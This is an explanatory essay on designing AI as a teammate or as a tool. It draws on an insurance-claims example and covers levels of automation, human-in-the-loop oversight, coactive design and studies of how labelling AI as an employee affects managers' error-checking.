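# AI as a teammate rather than a replacement: shared goals, inferred intent and the place of people in the system

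## Tools, teammates and full automation

Human-AI teaming is a way of organising work in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other's contributions and pursue a common goal. The alternatives are to use AI as a tool, which does what a person commands and has no share in running the job, or to automate the task fully, so that the AI completes it without any person's contribution. Engineers, psychologists, economists and the companies that sell the systems disagree about which arrangement to build. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the choice between tool and teammate to the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people should be able to think with a computer as they would with a colleague. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described the computer as one part of a larger system that extends a person's abilities and stays under that person's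 control.

### One job, three arrangements

When a pipe bursts under a kitchen sink, a claims adjuster at the insurance company has to work out what the water ruined, whether the policy covers it, what the repair should cost and how much to pay.

When AI is used as a tool, the adjuster runs the claim and uses software for parts of it. The developer interviewed in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) says that Encircle, which makes a claims app, produces roughly 1,000 "scopes" a day, each setting out the repair work a job needs. The software works from data gathered in the field and passes the result to Xactimate, a program for pricing repairs. *Claims AI's safest first win* (Green, 2026) describes a similar division of work, in which AI helps assemble the facts and a person still has to judge them.

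An adjuster and an AI working as a team would divide the work on the same claim, then keep redividing it as they learned things nobody could have planned for. Suppose the AI prices the damage from photographs while the adjuster inspects the kitchen. She finds an old stain behind a cabinet and reports it. The AI lowers its estimate, points out that the stain is above the pipe, and prompts her to check the ceiling. By the afternoon she has taken over pricing the cabinets, which turn out to be antiques, and the AI has taken over the correspondence with the plumber.

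Full automation removes the adjuster. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers CLARA Analytics, which sells what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. A vendor can use that phrase for a product that still leaves part of the job to people. A fair test of full automation is whether the claim can close without them. Mark Garrett of the research firm J.D. Power told Jergler that claimants who have already sent in photographs sometimes still have to take the vehicle to a shop for a final estimate. A process that includes that step is not fully automated, even if software does everything else.

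In the analysis behind TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier*, 98% of adjusters' Glassdoor job reviews mentioning AI were negative, the highest share for any occupation. People who post reviews are not a random sample of adjusters, and the percentage does not separate complaints about bad tools from complaints about being replaced.

### Goal, intent and context

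Suppose the adjuster now types one instruction to the AI: "Get the Okafors' kitchen claim paid by Friday."

Her goal is the outcome she wants, which here is for the family to have its repair money by the end of the week. Her intent is that goal together with the plan and limits she is currently committed to. She means to pay on the estimate in the file, to stay under the $15,000 she has authority to approve, and to wait for the plumber's report before releasing anything. None of this is in the sentence. The context is the facts, including what she knows, that make the plan sensible or not. Here, the Okafors' builder is free on Monday, and she believes the report will arrive on Thursday.

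Goal, intent and context can each change while another stays the same. If the adjuster's manager cuts her authority to $5,000, her intent has to change, though her goal for the family stays the same. If the builder cancels, the context has changed and the Friday deadline may no longer matter, but the AI will not learn that from rereading the instruction. Two adjusters could also share the goal and differ in intent, one paying the full sum and the other sending an advance. An AI that grasped only the goal might meet the deadline by paying without the plumber's report, which she would have forbidden if asked.

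### Levels of automation and places in the loop

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The best-known scale of automation also treats it as substitution. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published this ten-level scale in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does the job. At the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level seven the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level ten it decides and acts on its own.

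In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scheme by splitting a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An insurer might fully automate collecting photographs but barely automate the decision to pay, a difference that would be lost in a single overall rating. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. An adjuster who used to price cabinets and now checks a machine's prices has a different and possibly harder job.

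A second set of terms describes the person's position when the system acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these positions by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Someone who can do neither is out of the loop. In the claims example, an adjuster is in the loop if the payment waits for her approval, on the loop if it goes out unless she stops it, and out of the loop if she has no way to stop it. On the old scale, she is in the loop at level five and on the loop at level six.

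Many writers use the terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, which would include a worker who tagged photographs long before the Okafors' pipe burst. The narrow sense is the useful one for questions of control. In that sense, a system has a human in the loop if it is designed so that it cannot complete certain actions until a person decides or approves.

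People on the loop can have very different amounts of control. Someone watching live can stop a decision already under way, while someone who reads the logs each week can change only later decisions. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) are closer to the log reader, since they go through records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers. A person can also set limits before the system runs and revise them afterwards. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver oversees different decisions in different ways. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop for that decision. It picks a route by itself unless the driver overrides it. It brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although the driver may have adjusted the braking sensitivity beforehand. Whether the car has a human in the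 loop therefore depends on the decision.

Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said the current default is a human in the loop, who approves the system's actions before they are carried out. Many anticipated a move to people on the loop, who monitor the system and can stop it. One interviewee, from the energy industry, would reduce human involvement in stages as confidence in the system grows, though confidence can grow faster than reliability.

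### What a single scale leaves out

On a scale from "person does it" to "machine does it", each step up moves work from the person to the machine. That suits a job with fixed, separable parts, but not the burst-pipe team, where the adjuster's discovery changed the estimate and the new estimate then led her to check the ceiling. Graded step by step, their exchange would get the same level, say four, as a job in which she only clicked "accept" or "reject" on recommendations that nothing she did could alter, because in both the AI recommends and she decides. The two jobs differ in how far each party's work depends on the other's, which the scale does not measure.

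Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, similarly object that levels of automation are too coarse to describe complex human-machine interaction. Tong recounts how the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman partly addresses this by plotting human control and computer automation on separate axes. More automation then need not mean less human control, and a modern digital camera can score high on both. But two high scores still do not show whether photographer and camera adjust to each other. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected. The scale still works well for the narrower question of who has authority over one particular step.

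Baum and Laux come closer to joint work with a different test, which is whether the person could have formed the same judgment by independent means. A radiologist reviewing a mammogram that software has flagged could have, but a surgeon operating through a headset that displays the structures beneath the tissue could not, because the display supplies part of what the surgeon perceives. Baum and Laux concede that the distinction is a matter of degree.

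Some evidence suggests the omission matters in practice. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies and concluded that people and robots need designs that help them coordinate over time, not only designs that divide functions between them. They did not grade the quality of the individual studies, so their conclusion is better read as a description of the field's general direction than as a measured effect.

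### What counts as a team

Berretta and colleagues assembled the fullest current definition of human-AI teaming from earlier work. It requires one or more people and one or more AI systems that are at least partly autonomous. They act as team members with unique and complementary capabilities, and they depend on each other to reach a common goal. Their roles change as they work, so they have to coordinate and communicate. The team also needs shared intents, shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models (understandings of the task and team that are similar enough for each member to predict the others), and trust.

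Those last demands describe a good team more than a team in general, since two colleagues who distrust each other are still a team, even if a poor one. Without those demands, a team is defined by mutual dependence in the service of a common goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition. It reviews 133 studies in which people worked directly with a relatively autonomous agent toward a shared goal, and excludes work on people who were just using an AI-supported tool.

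Interdependence is the extent to which one party's result depends on what the other does. Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2012), in *Task Types And Team-Level Attributes*, brought together older classifications of human teams, and researchers now apply the resulting four kinds of interdependence to AI:

- Pooled: each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. An insurer that gives simple claims to an AI and difficult ones to adjusters, then adds up the month's settlements, works this way.
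- Sequential: one member must act before another can. The AI prices the damage, and then the adjuster accepts or changes the price.
- Reciprocal: two members go back and forth, as the adjuster and the AI did over the stain.
- Intensive: all the members interact as a unit. After a storm, two adjusters, a builder and an AI might replan a day's inspections together as reports of flooded streets come in.

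### Five kinds of team under one name

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, used this taxonomy to find out which types of team researchers have been studying. They narrowed 552 database records from before April 2025 to 53 experimental papers, one of which contained two studies. They coded all 54 studies on interdependence, whether members could swap roles, leadership and the pattern of communication, and grouped the studies that matched on all four. Five groups contained at least three studies.

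| Type of team | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles and leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | Different roles, one leader | An AI suggests a label for an image and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Different roles, shared leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly reconnaissance |
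| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Different roles, one leader | A person and an AI prepare orders in the cooking game *Overcooked* |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Same role, shared leadership | A person and an AI try to score goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Same role, shared leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

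Eight of the other twelve studies were each unlike any other, and the remaining four formed two matching pairs. None of the 54 studies had pooled interdependence, so these experiments did not test an arrangement like that of the insurer that sorts its claims into an AI pile and a human pile.

The most common type, the AI assistant, is also the least like a team. In these studies the person makes every final decision and could in principle do the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it difficult to say how such an AI is more than a tool. Roles were similarly uneven across the whole collection, with the AI advising in 32 studies and managing in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4.

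Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies (46%) drop out if unique capabilities and the standing of a teammate are required. Eighteen drop out because the AI is a tool, and the seven equanimity studies drop out because the person and the AI do the same job, so neither brings a capability the other lacks. I think excluding those seven reads "team" too strictly, since two footballers who can each play in either position are plainly still teammates.

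Results from one study can be hard to apply to another. Hughes and Habli give the example of a finding about shared leadership in *Rocket League*, which would be hard to apply to image labelling, where one person leads throughout. The number of people and AIs in a team isn't enough to show whether two studies are comparable, because three of the five types pair one person with one AI. Reviews that average results across many studies can hide these differences, including when they average augmentation (the gain over the same person working alone) or synergy (the gain over the person or the AI, whichever does better alone).

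But the argument rests on structure. Hughes and Habli did not test whether an effect found in one type of team disappears in another, and some effects may hold across team types. Only one author did the coding, and the search caught only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it could miss work on "human-autonomy teaming". The settings in the sampled papers were also mostly artificial: 29 experiments or simulations, 23 games and 2 studies in education.

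Their remedy is a checklist of twelve questions for anyone reporting an experiment, including how many members the team has, what its goal is, who does what, who leads and which kind of interdependence holds. Applying the questions to the insurance examples quickly shows how they differ. An experiment on labelling dog breeds is fairly relevant to an adjuster who accepts or rejects an AI's price, but much less relevant to one who exchanges findings with the AI while inspecting a wet kitchen floor.

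## The case for designing AI as a teammate

People who want AI designed as a teammate argue that people and machines are good at different things and that much serious work needs both. They think such work goes badly when a machine can do its own part but can't coordinate with anyone else.

### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, modeled the partnership between people and computers on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree. He distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In one, a machine extends a person's arm or eye and the person supplies all the direction. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole job, fall short, and leave the operators with whatever the machine can't do.

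Licklider based his case on his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting figures. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours putting the results into a common form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take. He studied only himself, and he said he hoped his experience wasn't typical.

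He therefore expected people to set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and make simple assessments of possible courses of action. He wanted it to help while a person was still working out what the problem was. It also had to be fast enough for uses such as commanding a battle, which would be over if the computer's advice took until the following week.

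Some of this division of labour is out of date. Licklider expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work around 1947, but language models now do much of this and also suggest hypotheses. He allowed for such changes, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does. He thought the period of symbiosis before then might last "10 or 500" years. His argument for partnership therefore holds only while people still add something to what the machine can do alone, which researchers can test by experiment.

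### Four requirements for a team player

Licklider described what each partner would contribute but said much less about how they would coordinate. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started from how people coordinate with each other and identified four requirements.

The first is what they call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Each party gives up some short-term aims, helps repair misunderstandings and warns the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car may not follow the usual rules. Aircraft automation can fail to give such a warning. When ice on the wings makes lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing.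 As it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may have to take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch. Klein and colleagues report that this kind of problem has figured in several aviation incidents and accidents. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late.

The second requirement is mutual predictability, because people can't plan around a partner whose actions they can't anticipate. Flight management systems, the most advanced automation on an airliner's flight deck, have left pilots wondering what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Making a machine more adaptable can make this worse, since a person can't easily learn to predict a system that keeps changing to suit them. This complicates the case for designing AI as a teammate, because adapting to a partner is also part of good teamwork.

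Directability, the third requirement, means that each party can change what the other does as conditions and priorities change. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) describes a program that lacked it, a planning tool that NASA's Ames Research Center supplied in 2002 for the Mars Exploration Rovers mission. Engineers entered the day's activities, typically 500 to 700 of them, with about as many constraints, then pressed a "Plan All" button and got a schedule that packed in as much science as the available resources allowed. But they nicknamed the program "the blender" because it rearranged everything so thoroughly that they struggled to check or change the result.

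The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, and the developers added one. A team of interface specialists then saw that pinning did not fix the underlying problem, so the developers changed the algorithm to disturb people's own placements as little as possible while still improving the overall plan. Johnson and Vera report that engineers could then plan much faster than expected, though they give no timings. NASA used the system on later Mars missions and the International Space Station. Vera works at Ames, so this is partly Ames's account of its own success. The case still shows that changing the interface may not be enough to make a program directable.

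The fourth requirement is common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. During a US Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. Everyone had access to the same information, but the brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen the event, so he called to check.

Meeting these requirements takes time and effort, and Klein and colleagues add that every team member must help limit both. A claims AI that asked the adjuster to confirm every line of an estimate would be predictable and easy to direct, but she might price the kitchen faster herself.

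Klein and colleagues relied on cases and observations rather than measured comparisons. They doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and thought future ones might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and anticipating little. Language models have since overcome much of this literal-mindedness. In *Toward Collaborative AI*, a review of AI agents in six fields, including software engineering, healthcare and finance, Rathnayake (2026) reports that agents can do their tasks competently but still often have trouble judging whether to go ahead or wait, when to switch strategy and when to bring in a person.

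### Why better machines might need more teamwork

Johnson and Vera argue that the need for collaborative skill grows as machines improve. They use the term "teaming intelligence" for the knowledge, skills and strategies that a person or machine needs to manage interdependence. Two pianists who can each play a piece alone still have to learn to play it as a duet. A more capable machine also takes on larger parts of a job, so more of other people's work depends on it.

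Their most detailed example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which is automated enough that, in principle, it could almost sail itself. It needed about 55 sailors, roughly a third of a frigate's crew. But those sailors trained for 18 months rather than six, and their average age was 30, compared with 21 on other navy ships. The ship could also achieve only about a third of a frigate's mission goals. On those figures, each sailor accomplished about as much as one on a frigate, after three times the training. Johnson and Vera blame designers who specified the automation without treating the crew as part of the system. That may be right, but they admit they have no data on how much effort went into teaming, and a slightly smaller ship with a small crew might achieve less for other reasons.

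They also claim that developers who aim at full automation end up building for collaboration. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners bumped around a room at random, while the later 980 model made a map, showed its owner what it had cleaned and let the owner schedule it. This stretches the idea of a team, since an owner who schedules a vacuum cleaner is using a tool. Their comparison of cars is also out of date. In 2019 they pointed out that Tesla had been selling its driver-assistance system for years, while Google's Waymo, which had dropped the human driver from its design, had no commercial product. Waymo has since opened a driverless taxi service.

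### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers engineers a method for deciding what to build, which the four requirements and the duet do not. The designer works out who depends on whom, then derives what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

The method separates two kinds of dependence. In hard dependence, one party lacks something it needs to do the job. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with a heavier load. In soft dependence, the party could manage alone but would do better with help. When the adjuster told the AI about the stain behind the cabinet, the dependence was soft, because the AI could have produced an estimate without her. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependence well often separates great teams from good ones.

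To find both kinds, the designer lists the steps of a task and the abilities each step requires. For every ability, the designer uses four colours to rate whoever might perform the step and whoever might support them.

| Colour | Rating as performer | Rating as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
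| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues apply the method to a small task from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist T. W. Fong. A robot driving across unfamiliar ground comes to an obstacle while a person supervises from a distance.

1. The designer lists what the step requires. The robot has to sense the obstacle and judge whether it can get past.
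2. The designer rates both parties. The robot's judgement is sometimes wrong, so it gets yellow as performer. The person could make that judgement more reliable, so the person gets yellow as supporter.
3. The designer decides whether to support this relationship. Since the dependence is soft, the robot could go without help and accept more mistakes. Suppose the designer chooses to let the person help.
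4. Three requirements follow. The person must be able to see the obstacle (observability). The person's answer must change what the robot does (directability). The person must also be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds (predictability).
5. The designer picks a mechanism that meets them. In Fong's system, an uncertain robot sent a picture of the obstacle to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question.
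6. The designer checks what the mechanism has changed. The robot might now wait for someone who has gone to lunch. Fong's robot made its own decision if no answer came in time, so the person's help stayed optional. Without that time limit, a soft dependence would have become a hard one.

The last step matters because solving one dependence often creates another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to help them find their way, and then needs to be able to control where the dog goes.

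A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition tested the coactive approach in 2013 at the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a tap, and drive a car. DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage autonomy. The coactive team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

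In the hose task, the operator could easily spot the hose and mark its position by dragging a virtual hose onto the image, so the team didn't write software to recognise it. The team tried to automate the grasp with a script that replayed recorded movements, but this failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't verify its own grip. The developers then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it. Over five runs the team used 50 such scripts, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

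The result shows that a team using coactive design could build an excellent system, but not how much the method contributed. The competing teams differed in talent and software as well as design philosophy, and the winners had put a large effort into their walking algorithm, where the operator could do little to help. Johnson and colleagues also concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. Three of the five people who wrote the 2004 paper on team players worked at the same Florida institute, so the theory, the method and its best-known test come from overlapping groups.

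However, the colour scheme does not guarantee a place for people. The ratings describe one machine at one stage of development, and designers have to revise them as it improves. In 2013 the team thought hose-recognition software would never be as reliable as the operator, but a designer today would want to check that again. If the machine were rated green at every step and the person red as its supporter, the method would give no reason to build a team.

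### Teammates that are not like people

In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US scientific advisory body held that an AI can be a teammate without having a personality or an equal say. The committee, writing for the military, defined a team by interdependent roles and a common goal, so one member can command another. It noted general agreement among researchers that a person should be in charge, for practical and ethical reasons. It also thought it misleading to give AI human-like features.

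The National Academies committee preferred to compare human-AI teams with pairs of people and animals. A search dog finds survivors by scent, and nobody expects it to search as its handler would or to explain itself in words. The two coordinate through signals and training. The dog can learn what its handler's behaviour means in a given situation without understanding what the handler believes. The committee calls this a theory of behaviour, as opposed to a theory of mind. This makes teaming look more achievable, because a machine might coordinate well with people without understanding them as they understand each other.

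Fluent language doesn't guarantee coordination. The committee describes a simulated crew flying a remotely piloted aircraft, in which an AI member could exchange messages with its human colleagues in a restricted form of English. But the AI didn't anticipate what information they would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually adopted the AI's habits, and the whole crew's coordination broke down.

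The animal comparison also has weaknesses. The committee expected AI teammates to specialise in narrow tasks, as animals do. That was reasonable in 2022 but doesn't fit a general-purpose model, which could price the Okafors' cabinets and also write the adjuster's report. People working with such a model may wonder whether it would do their job better, which a dog handler never has to. The committee listed as an open question whether models of human teams or human-animal teams suit AI at all.

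Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who plotted human control and automation on separate axes, objects to the teammate metaphor because he thinks it will mislead users about what they are getting. The committee saw merit in this objection and agreed that the AI of 2022 fell well short of being an effective teammate, but it kept the metaphor as a standard to build toward. It judged that a human-AI team would outperform both its human and AI members only if the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

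### Current systems and frameworks

Designers have begun to build these requirements into software based on language models. One is that goals can be renegotiated, which Klein and colleagues had asked for because a machine that can't revise its goals gets in the way when the situation changes. *Human Agent Framework* (2025), from Microsoft, argues that older "mixed-initiative" designs, which let either the person or the software take the lead, don't meet this requirement. They treat the structure of the task as fixed or implicit, and don't represent goals and workflows as things that anyone can edit. The paper proposes letting that structure change as the person and the agent refine their understanding of the work.

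COLLEAGUE, a project at the research institute SRI, tries to meet several of the team-player requirements in one system. SRI's *Turning AI into a problem-solving teammate* describes a "Collaboration Manager" that decides when the system's other agents should report progress, ask for clarification, or make or monitor a plan. Klein and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2004, citing agents that James Allen and George Ferguson had designed to manage replanning in teams of people and robots. COLLEAGUE also analyses pitch, volume and pauses in speech, which can show how urgent a request is, and its developers want it to estimate what the person knows and believes. They are building a version in which a robot works with a laboratory technician to develop and carry out experiments.

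SRI says the project has established proofs of concept but that it still has to measure COLLEAGUE's performance. The developers plan to replace its components one at a time with simpler versions to see how much each contributes. They then want to watch people solve real problems with the system, and eventually compare those teams with pairs of people. Melinda Gervasio, who leads the work, says it is relatively simple to measure whether a team completes its task, but still hard to devise practical measures of how well its members collaborate. The developers will need both kinds of measure, because a technician could enjoy working with a robot that slows the experiment down.

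## The case for designing AI as a tool

Some researchers want people and AI to keep working together but think "teammate" is the wrong model for the AI. They would give a person a powerful machine, let that person see and change what it does, and make clear who is responsible for the result.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that AI should be designed as a tool. He writes that "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", a remark aimed at Johnson and colleagues, who developed coactive design. He thinks designers who have a human colleague in mind neglect what computers do differently, such as running sophisticated algorithms and reading advanced sensors. A surgical robot is useful because it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach, and it can do this without behaving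 like a second surgeon.

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a designer can increase both. He illustrates this with four designs for a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief.

| Automation | Human control | How the pump works |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular times. |
| High | Low | The machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, which don't measure how much pain the patient feels. |
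| Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. To prevent an overdose, the pump locks for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and limits the total over a few hours. |
| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. |

Shneiderman prefers the last design, but it may not give the patient as much control as the simpler trigger. The patient still decides when to ask for relief, but the machine now sets the dose, and hospital staff hold some of the human control. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Without them, two designers could put the same pump in different places on the chart.

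He doesn't want every device to score high on both axes. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns that too much automation or too much human control can be deadly. Boeing's designers believed that an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. The danger of too much human control is why aircraft have a lock that keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

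Shneiderman's scheme, like coactive design, doesn't guarantee people a place in the system. He expects computers to take over more of a task as its setting becomes standardised, as happened with lifts. In 2020 he thought the idea of fully autonomous cars was giving way to designs with more human control, but driverless taxis have since gone into service.

In his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman offered designers alternative models, including "supertools" in place of intelligent agents and "tele-bots", which a person operates from a distance, in place of teammates. He wants interfaces to continuously display whatever the user is working on, give feedback on each action, and let the user quickly reverse actions and revise requests. This is close to the advice of the people he disagrees with, and much of it would also meet the team-player requirements that a machine be predictable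 and easy to direct.

The two approaches differ more when the machine could offer help nobody asked for. In the burst-pipe claim, the AI responded to news of the stain by prompting the adjuster to check the ceiling. A supertool might mark the stain's position on a plan of the kitchen and leave her to notice. In explaining Shneiderman's chart, Tong puts an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting in the corner with low automation and low control. That describes a bad teammate. Klein and colleagues also wanted team members to limit the effort that coordination demands, but an interruption is justified when it saves the Okafors' ceiling.

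### Blame, stakes and refusal

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued against robot teammates on psychological grounds. They compared robots with what teammates need, according to research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and will reject them from the team. They also stressed that a machine has no personal needs. It therefore gives nothing up for the team, unlike a colleague who stays late to finish a shared job. Groom and Nass wanted designers to look for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

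Their argument sets a high standard for team membership. A search dog and its handler can coordinate well even though the dog doesn't have a humanlike understanding of the search. Richter and Schwabe (2025) similarly argue that an AI can count as a team member without humanlike shared understanding.

AI's lack of needs matters more for responsibility. Suppose a junior adjuster pays the Okafors' claim because of a forged plumber's report. Her employer can ask her to explain, withhold her bonus, retrain her or dismiss her. She knows this beforehand, which gives her a reason to check the report. If her manager tells her to pay without a report, she can refuse, though she may face consequences.

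The insurer can't hold an AI to account in this way. It can replace the software, but the software has no pay, job or professional reputation to lose, even if it declines a request. Responsibility therefore has to stay with people and companies, including the adjuster who approves the payment, the manager who decided how to use the system and the vendor who sold it. If they call the AI a colleague, each of them may be tempted to shift some of the responsibility to it.

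This is a good reason not to make an AI answerable for a decision. But people can work as a team with something they answer for, as handlers do with their dogs. An adjuster and an AI could still depend on each other's work, and she could still have good reason to want an AI that adapts to what she finds.

### What the label does to people

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether people shift responsibility when they think of an AI as an employee. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on staff or workflow charts.

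The managers then reviewed five documents with errors built in. Those in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budget documents. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned managers to be told that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee or a human employee. The documents were the same regardless of the stated source.

Across the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label had several effects compared with "AI tool":

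- Managers caught fewer errors, by 7 percentage points, or about 16%.
- They asked for additional review more often, by 22 points, or about 44%.
- They assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a later article on the study, reports an 18% drop in errors caught but doesn't mention that the draft found the effect only in this subgroup. The draft therefore gives a company that has never put an AI on its org chart little reason to expect the same result.

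Wiles and colleagues had reason to expect the difference between organisations, because "employee" describes something real where an AI has an official role but may sound like marketing elsewhere. One manager they interviewed said a mistake by the AI was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, Wiles told PYMNTS that someone who names a spreadsheet Steve may likewise come to believe that Steve made a mistake.

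MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that the managers checked work most carefully when they thought a person had done it, less carefully when they thought an AI tool had, and least carefully when the AI was labeled an employee.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. The magazine SUCCESS reports that the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable. If 23% of those managers had AI on their charts, the key comparisons rest on roughly 60 people per label. The employee and tool conditions also differed in more than the label. The AI employee, unlike the tool, had a name, Alex-3. Managers in the tool group were told that they had used the tool themselves, so the documents may have felt like their own work. Either difference could have affected how closely managers read the documents.

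The extra reviews might also have caught some of the missed errors, though they would take a second person's time. The percentages imply that even managers who thought a tool had produced the documents caught fewer than half of the errors. Changing the label back to "tool" would therefore leave much of the problem with human review unsolved.

Other studies looked at whether calling an AI a "teammate" makes people more willing to use it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 505 students read about an imaginary team getting a new AI, described to some as a "tool" and to others as a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" saw the AI as more capable of pursuing goals and of having experiences. Seeing it as goal-directed went with slightly higher ratings of its usefulness, its ease of use and the students' intention to work with it, by 0.09 to 0.13 of a scale point. But when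 the analysis controlled for these perceptions, the "teammate" label itself lowered the ratings by 0.27 to 0.42 of a point.

The two effects partly cancelled out, so the label could look harmless in a simple comparison of the groups. Separating them depends on statistical assumptions, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not how much of a mind the students saw in the AI. The students also never used the system. But in a survey of 751 employees who did use AI at work, those who regarded it as a teammate tended to rate it more highly. They may have come to see it that way because it had served them well, rather than because a manager announced that it was a teammate. Harris-Watson, a psychologist quoted in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, warns that such an announcement could make employees feel their organisation is devaluing them.

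People don't always blame an AI for failures. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose how much to contribute to a group. Those who played with a member labelled as AI considered it part of the team, though more a tool than a teammate, and most said they wouldn't blame it for failures. The experiment compared an AI label with a human one, so it doesn't show the effect of calling an AI a teammate. Participants also faced no professional consequences if they were blamed, whereas a manager who signs off a budget could.

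### When a program feels like a teammate

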